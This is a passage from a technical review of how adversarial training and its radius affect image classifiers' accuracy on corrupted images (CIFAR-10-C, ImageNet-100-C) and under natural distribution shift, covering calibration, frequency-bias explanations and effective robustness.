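| 0.05 | frost (80.6 to 87.5), elastic distortion (84.4 to 87.2) |
| 0.08 | snow (82.8 to 86.9), JPEG compression (79.3 to 90.4) |
| 0.1 | motion blur (79.1 to 82.3), defocus blur (83.8 to 87.1), zoom blur (79.7 to 86.0) |
| 0.15 | pixelation (76.7 to 90.2), shot noise (60.1 to 87.0) |
| 0.2 | Gaussian noise (47.1 to 85.1), glass blur (56.6 to 81.6) |
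| 0.5 | impulse noise (51.5 to 79.7) |

Accuracy on frost and elastic distortion is equally high at a training radius of 0.08. The ordinary network handles glass blur and the three kinds of noise worst, and accuracy on each of these four corruptions peaks at a radius of 0.15 or above.

A radius that improves accuracy on one corruption can reduce it on another. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raises accuracy on impulse noise by 4.6 points but lowers it on frost by 7.2 points, leaving it slightly below the ordinary network's. The peak in average accuracy at 0.1 therefore depends on the mix of corruptions in the benchmark. Average accuracy would peak at about 0.2 on the noise corruptions alone and at about 0.01 on the four weather corruptions alone.

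In Kireev and colleagues' results, average accuracy on weather corruptions is 86.3% with ordinary training and 85.8% with ℓ2 adversarial training at a radius of 0.1. This contradicts their statement that ℓ2 adversarial training helps with every group of corruptions. Accuracy rises on snow and frost, but a large drop on fog cancels those gains.

Still, a single training radius works well across corruptions. Choosing the best network for each corruption would require knowing the corruption in advance, and would give an average accuracy of 85.9%, only 2.5 points more than the network trained at 0.1. Most of that difference comes from fog and contrast.

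### A larger network and separate validation corruptions

Kireev and colleagues repeated the search with WideResNet-28-10 to see whether the gain was limited to a small network. Corruption accuracy was 75.6% with ordinary training, 84.8% at the best ℓ∞ radius and 85.5% at the best ℓ2 radius. These gains of 9.2 and 9.9 points are about a point larger than those on the 18-layer network.

Kireev and colleagues first chose the best radius using the same 15 corruptions on which they reported the result. This slightly favours adversarial training, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. They then chose again using the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning, and on CIFAR-10 they got the same radius as before for each norm. Overfitting to the test corruptions was not very likely anyway, because they were choosing only one setting and the gain was 8 points.

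This check is limited because speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the main set, as Kireev and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the choice of radius carries over to similar corruptions, but it doesn't test very different ones.

### Calibration on corrupted pictures

A network also reports a confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. If it is right on 70% of the pictures where it reports 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 20 points. Expected calibration error averages such gaps. Kireev and colleagues sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence and computed

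calibration error = sum over bins of (share of pictures in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

On CIFAR-10-C, calibration error falls from 16.6% with ordinary training to 10.8% at the best ℓ∞ radius and 10.5% at the best ℓ2 radius. Temperature rescaling is a simple way to remove part of the ordinary network's error. It divides all the output scores by one constant, which changes the confidence but not the label. After Kireev and colleagues rescaled the scores using a constant chosen on clean images, the error was 11.3% for the ordinary network and 5.8% for the ℓ2 network, so adversarial training reduces the error beyond what rescaling alone achieves. On clean images, the ℓ2 network's error is slightly higher than the ordinary network's, at 3.7% compared with 2.9%.

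Calibration error is a poor guide to choosing the radius, because it tends to keep falling as the radius grows, well after accuracy has started to fall. Kireev and colleagues expected this. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set, even though it has learned nothing.

The improvement in calibration doesn't extend to larger images either. On ImageNet-100-C, a corrupted set covering 100 ImageNet classes, ℓ∞ adversarial training raised the calibration error from 10.0% to 12.4%. ℓ2 adversarial training lowered it to 9.4%, but after rescaling its error was 6.5%, about the same as the 6.4% for ordinary training. The paper's statement that all its adversarial training methods significantly improve calibration is therefore true only of CIFAR-10.

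### Whether the most robust network does worse

Kireev and colleagues conclude that selecting the most robust network does not give the best accuracy on corruptions. Their sweep supports this only indirectly, because they reported robust accuracy for only a few networks, each trained at the radius that gave the best accuracy on corruptions. For the rest, we have to assume that the network trained at the largest radius is the most robust. That assumption is reasonable for attacks at 8/255 but poor for small attacks. In Hou and Liu's grid, for example, the network trained at 1/255 resists attacks at 1/255 better than the one trained at 8/255.

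In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) used PGD to train an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at every ℓ∞ radius from 1/255 to 12/255. They tested each network on corrupted images and against 20-step PGD attacks at several budgets. They averaged corruption accuracy over 19 corruption types, the usual 15 plus the four meant for tuning.

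| Training radius | Clean | Corruptions | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.58 | 66.00 | 18.15 | 1.49 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 92.25 | 81.80 | 71.84 | 41.50 | 7.74 |
| 2/255 | 91.79 | 81.97 | 77.85 | 56.39 | 19.37 |
| 3/255 | 90.16 | 81.28 | 79.01 | 62.54 | 29.25 |
| 4/255 | 89.09 | 80.19 | 79.08 | 65.46 | 36.20 |
| 6/255 | 86.35 | 77.83 | 77.77 | 67.82 | 44.29 |
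| 8/255 | 83.63 | 75.46 | 76.69 | 68.50 | 48.77 |
| 10/255 | 80.32 | 72.62 | 74.13 | 66.88 | 51.08 |
| 12/255 | 76.50 | 69.37 | 71.01 | 65.20 | 52.53 |

Robust accuracy at the usual evaluation radius of 8/255 rises with every increase in the training radius, while corruption accuracy falls with every increase above 2/255. The network that best resists attacks at 8/255 has the lowest corruption accuracy of all the adversarially trained networks, 12.6 points below the best.

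The conflict almost disappears with smaller attacks. At an attack budget of 2/255, the most robust network is the one trained at 4/255, and its corruption accuracy is only 1.8 points below the best. At 1/255, Sridhar and colleagues found that the network trained at 2/255 was both the most robust and the most accurate on corruptions. Whether the most robust network is a bad choice for corrupted images therefore depends on the attack budget used to measure robustness. The robust accuracies come from 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. AutoAttack would lower them but is unlikely to reverse a ranking with gaps this wide.

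The two sweeps agree well where they overlap. On the usual 15 corruptions, the networks of Sridhar and colleagues average 81.0% at 1/255, 81.2% at 2/255 and 74.5% at 8/255. The earlier sweep's averages were 82.7% at 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255. The best radius also varies between corruptions in a similar way. It is 1/255 for frost, 3/255 for impulse noise and 4/255 for glass blur. Sridhar and colleagues also tested WideResNet-28-10 at even-numbered radii, where accuracy again peaked at 2/255, at 84.0%, and fell to 76.7% at 8/255 and 68.5% at 12/255. They didn't train that network at 1/255, so its true peak could be at a smaller radius.

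The ordinary network in this study is poor. Its clean accuracy of 85.58% is almost ten points below that of the ordinary network in the earlier sweep, perhaps because it trained for only 50 epochs (passes through the data) while the others trained for 200. The apparent 16-point gain from adversarial training is therefore far too large, and the study is useful mainly for comparing the adversarially trained networks with each other.

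The paper also gives two sets of clean accuracies for the same networks. Several entries differ only before the decimal point, such as 88.25% and 92.25% for the network trained at 1/255. The table above uses the second set because that network scored 90.62% on pictures with altered brightness, which would be strange if it scored only 88.25% on the originals.

If the second set is right, it also explains the shape of the curve. Corruption accuracy is clean accuracy minus the points lost to corruptions. In the sweep by Kireev and colleagues, the ordinary network loses 20.5 points to corruptions, and the network trained at 1/255 loses only 10.6. Further increases in the radius reduce this loss much less. In the second sweep, it falls from 9.8 points at a radius of 2/255 to 7.1 at 12/255, while clean accuracy drops by 15.3 points. The network keeps getting less sensitive to corruptions, but its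 clean accuracy falls by more, which fits the explanation Kireev and colleagues give for the drop in corruption accuracy.

Sridhar and colleagues suggest a different cause, inside the network. Many networks contain units that pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one, so a corruption has a large effect when it pushes an input across zero. They found that the average input to the last such units was further from zero in networks trained at smaller radii. This is weak evidence, because an average can be far from zero while many individual inputs are close to it, and they didn't test whether moving the inputs would change corruption accuracy.

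### Larger pictures and larger models

Both sets of radius curves come from CIFAR-10, which has small images. Kireev and colleagues also ran their search on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class at 224 by 224 pixels, and the benefit nearly vanished on that dataset.

| Training | Clean | Corruptions | Mildest severity | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6 | 47.5 | 70.9 | 25.4 |
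| ℓ∞, best radius | 86.5 | 47.7 | 70.6 | 27.4 |
| ℓ2, best radius | 86.3 | 48.4 | 70.1 | 27.9 |

The ℓ∞ gain of 0.2 points could easily be chance. The ℓ2 gain of 0.9 points is more likely to be real, but it comes only from the three higher severities, and the network is slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on mild corruptions. A bigger radius would probably not have helped, because the search covered ℓ∞ radii up to 4/255 and ℓ2 radii up to 0.2, and Kireev and colleagues widened it whenever the best value lay at the edge. The choice of tuning corruptions does not explain the small gains either, since tuning on the four separate corruptions led to a different ℓ∞ radius but the same 47.7% test accuracy.

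They give only the best result for each norm on ImageNet-100, so the shape of the curve there is unknown. The result still helps explain the 10-point losses that Rusak and colleagues found. At a small enough radius, adversarial training on ImageNet pictures barely lowers accuracy on clean or corrupted images. The published networks had lost about 15 points of clean accuracy, which suggests that their radius was well above the best one for corruptions. Nobody in this dispute retrained the full ImageNet networks at smaller radii, so this remains an inference.

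For newer architectures, the evidence is mostly about adversarial training in general rather than the radius. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models, including transformers, on seven datasets that differ from the training data, one of them ImageNet-C. For a given architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the seven. Better architectures had not removed this conflict, even though the best adversarially trained model, a Swin Transformer, had more than 60% robust accuracy at 4/255. These results don't show whether a much smaller radius would turn the losses into gains, as it did on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet-100 result suggests any gains would be small.

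## Why a larger worst-case radius need not help against corruptions

A worst-case radius of 0.5 guarantees nothing about changes larger than 0.5, and nearly every common corruption is larger. A classifier can also be accurate on corrupted images even when a very small change to an image could make it fail, because common corruptions are not chosen to cause errors.

A classifier could be right within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of every CIFAR-10 test image and wrong everywhere else. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 would be 100%, but its corruption accuracy would be about 1%, because only one of the 75 corrupted versions of the test set, the mildest defocus blur, moves images by less than 0.5 on average.

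Real networks are nothing like this, but the distances are ones that Kireev and colleagues measured. The table gives these ℓ2 distances for six corruptions, with the accuracy of the researchers' ordinary network and of the network trained at 0.1, the best ℓ2 radius.

| Corruption | Distance, smallest to largest | Ordinary network | Trained at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.3 to 13.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
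| Fog | 2.8 to 10.2 | 88.5 | 77.5 |
| Contrast | 2.8 to 9.5 | 76.4 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2 to 5.3 | 47.1 | 83.4 |
| Defocus blur | 0.4 to 3.0 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| JPEG compression | 1.6 to 2.4 | 79.3 | 90.2 |

Even the smallest of these corruptions changes an image by four times the training radius, and most change it by at least fifteen times the radius. The size of the change is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. Brightness changes images the most but lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by less than 2 points, while Gaussian noise changes them less than half as much and halves its accuracy.

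### Two classifiers under noise and under an offset

The artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is simple enough that the effect of a corruption can be calculated exactly. They considered only attacks on it, so the calculation below is an illustration, not one of their results.

As before, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and each of the 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03 in the direction of the label and standard deviation 1. On a typical example, an ℓ∞ attacker can defeat a classifier that averages the weak features by changing each one by about 0.03, but must change the strong feature by 1 to defeat a classifier that uses only the strong feature. The strong-feature classifier therefore has a worst-case ℓ∞ radius more than thirty times as large.

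Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every feature:

1. The variance of each weak feature doubles. The average still has mean 0.03 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation rises from 0.01 to 0.0141.
2. The averaging classifier is right with probability Φ(0.03/0.0141) = Φ(2.12), or about 98.3%.
3. The noise reverses the sign of the strong feature 15.9% of the time, so the strong-feature classifier is right with probability 0.95 × 0.841 + 0.05 × 0.159, or about 80.7%.

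The classifier with the much smaller ℓ∞ radius scores almost 18 points higher. Suppose instead that the corruption adds 0.03 to every feature, as a brighter exposure raises every pixel. For examples with label +1, the mean of the weak features rises to 0.06, and the classifier that averages them is almost always right. For label −1, the mean becomes zero, and that classifier is right half the time. Overall it scores 75%, while the strong-feature classifier still scores 95%.

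| Change | ℓ2 length | Average of weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | about 100 | 98.3% | 80.7% |
| Constant offset of 0.03 | 3 | 75% | 95% |
| Worst ℓ∞ attack at 0.03 | 3 | 50% | 95% |

The ℓ2 margin, the Euclidean distance from an example to the boundary where the answer changes, explains the result under noise. It is typically 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 for the averaging classifier and exactly 1 for the other. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any direction, regardless of the number of features. A typical example must therefore move three standard deviations to cross the averaging classifier's boundary, but only one to cross the other's.

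The same margins give the wrong answer for the offset, because they measure the distance to the closest boundary and not the direction in which a corruption pushes. The offset has length 3, three times the strong-feature classifier's margin, but only 0.03 of it points towards that classifier's boundary. Almost all of it points along the line to the averaging classifier's boundary, so for half the examples it is the worst attack of its size on the averaging classifier.

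### Why a small radius helps all the same

The noise result suggests that increasing the ℓ2 margin should help against random noise far outside the training ball. Ford and colleagues make this exact for a flat boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies of a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

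where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is much further away, at 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54.

The same formula shows how a tiny training radius can matter at such distances. Suppose training moves the boundary 0.1 farther away, from 0.23 to 0.33. The error rate in noise then falls from 1% to Φ(−3.33), or about 0.04%. This removes more than 95% of the errors, even though the noise is over fifty times as long as the shift.

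Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how closely the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts for a flat boundary, whether the network was trained normally, on noisy images or adversarially. The adversarially trained network departed from the line the most. Its nearest errors were further away than its accuracy in noise would predict, so adversarial training had increased the worst-case distance by more than it had improved resistance to noise.

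One clear exception to the rule is the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which became more resistant to small attacks but no more accurate in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat. Another exception is their panda photograph. The network labelled 0.1% of its noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But the closest error they found, "indri", was at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it. The "indri" region must be so small or oddly shaped that random noise almost never reaches it, although a deliberate search does.

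The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, the typical distance to an error is greatest when the boundary is flat. To keep most noisy copies at least 0.5 from any error at σ = 0.1, a classifier would need an error rate in noise below one in three million.

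However, the inequality concerns the distance from noisy pictures, while robust accuracy usually concerns the distance from clean ones. Kireev and colleagues cite the inequality as showing that better adversarial robustness improves robustness to Gaussian noise. For robustness around clean pictures, this is only a pattern that Ford and colleagues observed in some networks, and the MNIST network does not follow it.

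### Training on noise instead of attacks

If a larger margin helps because it reduces errors on noisy images, training on such images might seem a simpler way to get the same benefit. Kireev and colleagues compared the two methods and found an important difference in what they control.

In 3,072 dimensions, Gaussian noise with a given σ almost always has nearly the same length, σ × √3,072. Training with σ = 0.05 therefore lowers the average loss on a thin shell about 2.77 away from each picture, but the objective does not control the loss inside the shell. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 lowers the worst loss found anywhere in a much smaller ball, which includes the clean picture at its centre.

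On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with noise levels from 0 to 0.1, a network trained only on images with noise at σ = 0.05 had its lowest loss just below that level. Its loss rose again as the noise became weaker. The network had overfitted to the amount of noise as well as the type. Adding noise to only half the training images largely fixed this. The network with ℓ2 adversarial training did not have the problem.

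The last two columns below are averages of the accuracies they give for individual corruptions.

| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 3 noise corruptions | 12 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 80.1 |
| Gaussian noise on every picture | 92.5 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2 | 85.0 | 89.8 | 83.9 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training at 0.1 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.8 |

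Training with noise on every picture helps most on the noise corruptions. It also helps with glass blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, frost and snow, but it hurts so much on others, especially fog and contrast, that the average over the 12 non-noise corruptions falls slightly. Training with noise on half the pictures gives the best overall score, but it has an unfair advantage because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. On the 12 non-noise corruptions, it ties with adversarial training. So, at least on CIFAR-10, adversarial training clearly beats training with noise on every picture, but not training with noise on half of them.

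Overfitting to one noise level was worse on ImageNet-100. Adding noise to every training picture lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%, even though the search over noise levels included noise as weak as σ = 0.001. Adding noise to half the pictures raised corruption accuracy to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. That network still overfit somewhat, since its loss at σ = 0.2 was about 1.6 times its loss at σ = 0.45.

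Varying the noise level during training doesn't remove every kind of overfitting. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noise whose strength changed from batch to batch. The network was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise directly to the test images, but only 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same noise after JPEG compression. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

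Kireev and colleagues also tried penalizing the slope of the loss around each training picture. At very small settings, this penalty is equivalent to both adversarial training and noise training, but its best setting reached only 78.3% corruption accuracy. A flatter loss right next to the clean picture is therefore not enough to explain the gain from adversarial training.

### Clean accuracy minus the drop

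The margin argument explains why adversarial training helps, but not why the benefit peaks at an intermediate radius. As in the ℓ∞ sweeps, the peak arises because a larger radius reduces the accuracy lost to corruptions (the drop) but also lowers clean accuracy.

Kireev and colleagues' ordinary network is 95.1% accurate on clean images and loses 20.5 points on corrupted ones. Their network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 is 93.6% accurate on clean images and loses 10.2 points. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points but reduced the drop by 10.3, so accuracy on corrupted images rose by 8.8 points. Raising the radius further helps only while it reduces the drop by more than it lowers clean accuracy.

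At a radius of 1, a smaller drop under corruption can no longer make up for the lost clean accuracy. The network trained at this radius is 79.0% accurate on images with altered brightness, a corruption that lowers the other two networks' accuracy by less than 2 points each, so its clean accuracy is probably about 81%. Even if corruptions did it no harm, it would still score below the 83.4% that the network trained at 0.1 achieves on corrupted images. Its actual corruption accuracy is 73.7%, a drop of about 7 points. The tenfold increase in radius has reduced the drop by about 3 more points and lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points.

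A small drop is thus no merit in itself. A classifier that gives the same answer to every picture has a drop of zero.

The average also hides corruptions on which the drop grows. As the radius increases from 0 to 0.1, the drop shrinks from 48.0 to 10.2 points on Gaussian noise, but grows from 6.6 to 16.1 on fog and from 18.7 to 30.1 on contrast. Lower clean accuracy can't account for these increases.

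| ℓ2 training radius | Fog | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 93.3 |
| 0.01 | 86.7 | 72.3 | 93.2 |
| 0.1 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 92.0 |
| 1 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 79.0 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast already falls at the smallest radius in the sweep, where accuracy on brightness has barely changed. No choice of radius avoids these losses, so something other than the size of the margin must be causing them.

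### Fine detail and broad patterns

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, look for the cause in the scale of the patterns a network uses. The Fourier transform represents any picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur texture. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies.

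Corruptions differ in whether they mainly affect an image's fine detail or its broad patterns. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, so fine detail makes up a larger share of it than of a photograph. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter broad patterns. Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which would improve accuracy under noise and blur but reduce it under fog and contrast changes.

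Such a shift probably happens because fine detail in photographs is faint. An attacker with a small budget can overwrite it but cannot reverse the stronger, broad patterns. Adversarial training makes a linear classifier drop features whose link to the label is weaker than the budget, and it may make a deep network drop fine detail for the same reason.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea by adding a single wave pattern of ℓ2 length 4 to CIFAR-10 pictures, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was far more accurate at high frequencies and slightly less accurate at the very lowest. In a second test, they filtered random noise to a narrow frequency band and fixed its length at 8. The ordinary network had less than half the adversarially trained network's error rate when the noise was only at the lowest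 frequencies, but a much higher error rate when it was at high frequencies.

These tests show that the networks differ in the predicted way, but adversarial training changes other things too, so networks trained without it provide better evidence. Yin and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary network with a filter in front of it. A low-pass filter removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter removes the broadest patterns.

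| | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 87.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 80.2 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 82.8 |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 81.0 |

Removing fine detail alone reproduced the pattern, with large gains on blur, a smaller gain on noise, and losses on fog and contrast. This filtered network had a higher average accuracy than the adversarially trained one. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on everything, but much more on blur and noise than on fog.

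The contrast figures are less certain than the rest. Yin and colleagues cite Ford and colleagues' results at the most severe contrast level, where an ordinary network scores 85.7% and an adversarially trained one scores 55.3%. An ordinary network should not do better at the worst level than its 82.3% average over all five, so the two sets of figures probably come from different networks or different versions of the corruption. Both sets show lower accuracy with adversarial training, but the loss could be anywhere from 5 to 30 points.

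To compare all the corruptions at once, Yin and colleagues computed the share of each one's energy that lies in fine detail:

share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖².

C(x) is the corrupted image and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. The adversarially trained network tended to gain more over the ordinary one when a larger share of the corruption was in high frequencies.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, found the same trade-off with a different method. They smoothed the output of a network's first layer by penalising differences between neighbouring values. On ImageNet-100, the average error on corrupted pictures fell from 40.9% to 35.9%. Error fell on all the high-frequency corruptions but rose on fog, contrast and brightness. It also rose on clean pictures, from 11.8% to 14.8%. Neither the filter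 nor the smoothing involves an attacker, so the losses on fog and contrast seem to come from giving up fine detail, whatever the method.

### Where the frequency account falls short

Robustness to a corruption depends on more than the corruption's frequencies. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise" by matching the strength of random noise to that of fog at every frequency. Training on it made the network more robust to single wave patterns at low frequencies but less accurate on real fog at every severity. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst.

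Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to do without fine, high-frequency detail, because photographs contain relatively little of it, but can't do without the broad, low-frequency patterns that make up most of the picture. Training on low-frequency noise teaches the network to ignore the information it needs to classify images in fog.

Training on a different low-frequency change does help. Saikia and colleagues took a network trained with AugMix, a method that blends several altered copies of each picture, and trained it further on pictures with altered contrast. Accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness without reducing clean accuracy. It also improved on some kinds of noise but fell on blur, a pattern that a simple split between high and low frequencies would not predict.

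Fog noise and altered contrast both act at low frequencies, so the difference between them must lie in what they do there. Random noise adds a pattern to the picture, whereas fog and lower contrast fade the picture itself. Fading shrinks every difference between pixels, so a network that has learned to disregard small differences may also disregard the object. This conjecture would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast even at tiny radii. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the low-pass filter also lowered accuracy on both without teaching the network to disregard small changes in general.

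A more direct test is to change which frequencies a network relies on without changing the training pictures. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (Chan, Ong and Tan, 2022) did this by adding a term to the training loss. The term shifts the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss, towards low frequencies or, with the opposite sign, towards high ones. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained on CIFAR-10 against the single-step FGSM attack at 8/255.

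| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary, shifted to low frequencies | 93.1 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 54.3 |
| FGSM, shifted to high frequencies | 83.2 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 62.9 |
| FGSM | 84.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| FGSM, shifted to low frequencies | 79.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 76.6 |

The three FGSM rows match the prediction exactly. Moving towards low frequencies raises accuracy on noise and lowers it on fog and contrast, and moving towards high frequencies does the reverse.

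These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the term that shifted the FGSM network to low frequencies also made it robust. The plain FGSM network had overfitted to its single-step attack and was only 0.01% accurate under PGD, while the version shifted to low frequencies was 46.3% accurate. That version's results on corruptions are close to those of a network trained with PGD, so its losses on fog could come from the new robustness rather than the shift in frequency. Comparing plain FGSM with the version shifted to high frequencies avoids this problem, since neither resists PGD. Those two differ by 4 to 7 points in the predicted directions, but results for the same method varied by 3 to 7 points between runs.

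The two ordinary networks give the clearest comparison, because they have the same clean accuracy and neither was trained on attacks. The shift to low frequencies raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 5.6 points, as predicted. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points on contrast and rose slightly on fog, both within the variation between runs. So relying less on fine detail helps with noise, but a mild shift need not reduce accuracy on fog. Chan and colleagues report that stronger shifts gave worse results overall.

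Which frequencies a network relies on is also a poor predictor of its overall performance. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ImageNet networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training, including adversarial training at several radii. They measured each network's reliance on low and high frequencies by its accuracy on filtered pictures, relative to its clean accuracy. Neither measure predicted performance across ordinary, corrupted, stylised and attacked pictures, and trends among the adversarially trained networks often differed from those among the rest. In some tests, networks that relied more on high frequencies generalized better. These results mean that a shift towards low frequencies is not an improvement in itself, but they do not contradict Yin and colleagues, whose claim is about which corruptions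 a network handles well, not how well it does overall.

Frequency bands also leave out much of what a picture contains. The Fourier transform describes each wave pattern by its strength (amplitude) and the position of its crests (phase). Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023), in *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with every amplitude set to the same value. The network still classified 87.2% of normal test pictures correctly, so the phases alone carry most of the information about the class.

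They used this to change adversarial training, combining the phases of a clean picture with the amplitudes of its attacked version, and the reverse, and training on the results instead of the usual attacked pictures. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points over standard PGD training, robust accuracy by 6.1 and corruption accuracy by 4.9. The gap between the corruptions it handled best and worst was 6.5 points, compared with 28.5 points, between brightness and contrast, for Kireev and colleagues' network trained at 0.1. The large losses on fog and contrast therefore come from the usual form of adversarial training, and a network can resist attacks without them.

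## Adversarial training under natural distribution shift

Adversarial training with a small radius clearly helped with the synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, but there is little sign of a similar gain under natural distribution shift, where pictures are taken with other cameras, in other rooms or from other angles.

### Effective robustness

Classifiers with higher clean accuracy usually do better on shifted pictures too, so a high score there may only mean that the classifier is good in general. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues worked out how accuracy on shifted data depends on clean accuracy among ordinary models. They call this baseline β. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the baseline:

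ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) ).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. To find β, they converted every accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)) and fitted a straight line through the ordinary models.

Relative robustness, τ, is the change in a model's shifted accuracy when a robustness method is added. Suppose an ordinary network is 90% accurate on the original pictures and 76% accurate on the shifted ones, and adversarial training changes these figures to 80% and 72%. If ordinary networks with 80% clean accuracy typically score 60% on the shifted pictures, the new network has an effective robustness of 72 − 60 = 12 points. Its relative robustness is 72 − 76 = −4 points, so adversarial training made the network less accurate on the shifted pictures as well as the original ones. A useful method needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

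### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including seven natural distribution shifts. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a robustness method such as adversarial training, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

Four of the natural shifts are datasets that people collected differently from ImageNet, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Among ordinary models, the fitted line accounts for nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet. Adversarial training gave little or no gain above the line. A few adversarially trained models were above it on one set of video frames, but that is where the line fits worst. Robustness to PGD attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of −0.05).

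Larger training sets were a partial exception. They gave some models an effective robustness of 1 to 2 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.2 points. The most accurate model in this group lost 7.5 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, instead of the expected 8.6.

Adversarial training did produce effective robustness on two other kinds of shift. One test takes short video clips and scores a model on its worst frame among those within ten frames of a chosen one, so it resembles an adversarial attack that uses natural changes. On the two video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so they were still less accurate than ordinary networks.

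The other exception is ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A network that combined PGD training with denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. This is a real improvement, though the denoising layers may account for some of it.

Later work has made training data look much more important. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that accuracy usually falls by 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet for models trained on ImageNet. The original CLIP, which learned from web images and captions, lost less than 7 points. TeCoA, a version of CLIP with extra adversarial training on ImageNet, lost more than 32 points. Its larger loss may have as much to do with the narrower data as with the attacks.

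### Small radii on other shifts

Taori and colleagues tested published adversarially trained networks without retraining them, so the training radii may have been too large for natural shifts, as they probably were for ImageNet-C in the early tests. Kireev and colleagues provide a partial check, since they tested ImageNet-100 networks whose settings they had tuned on corrupted images on three other shifts.

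| Training | Clean | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
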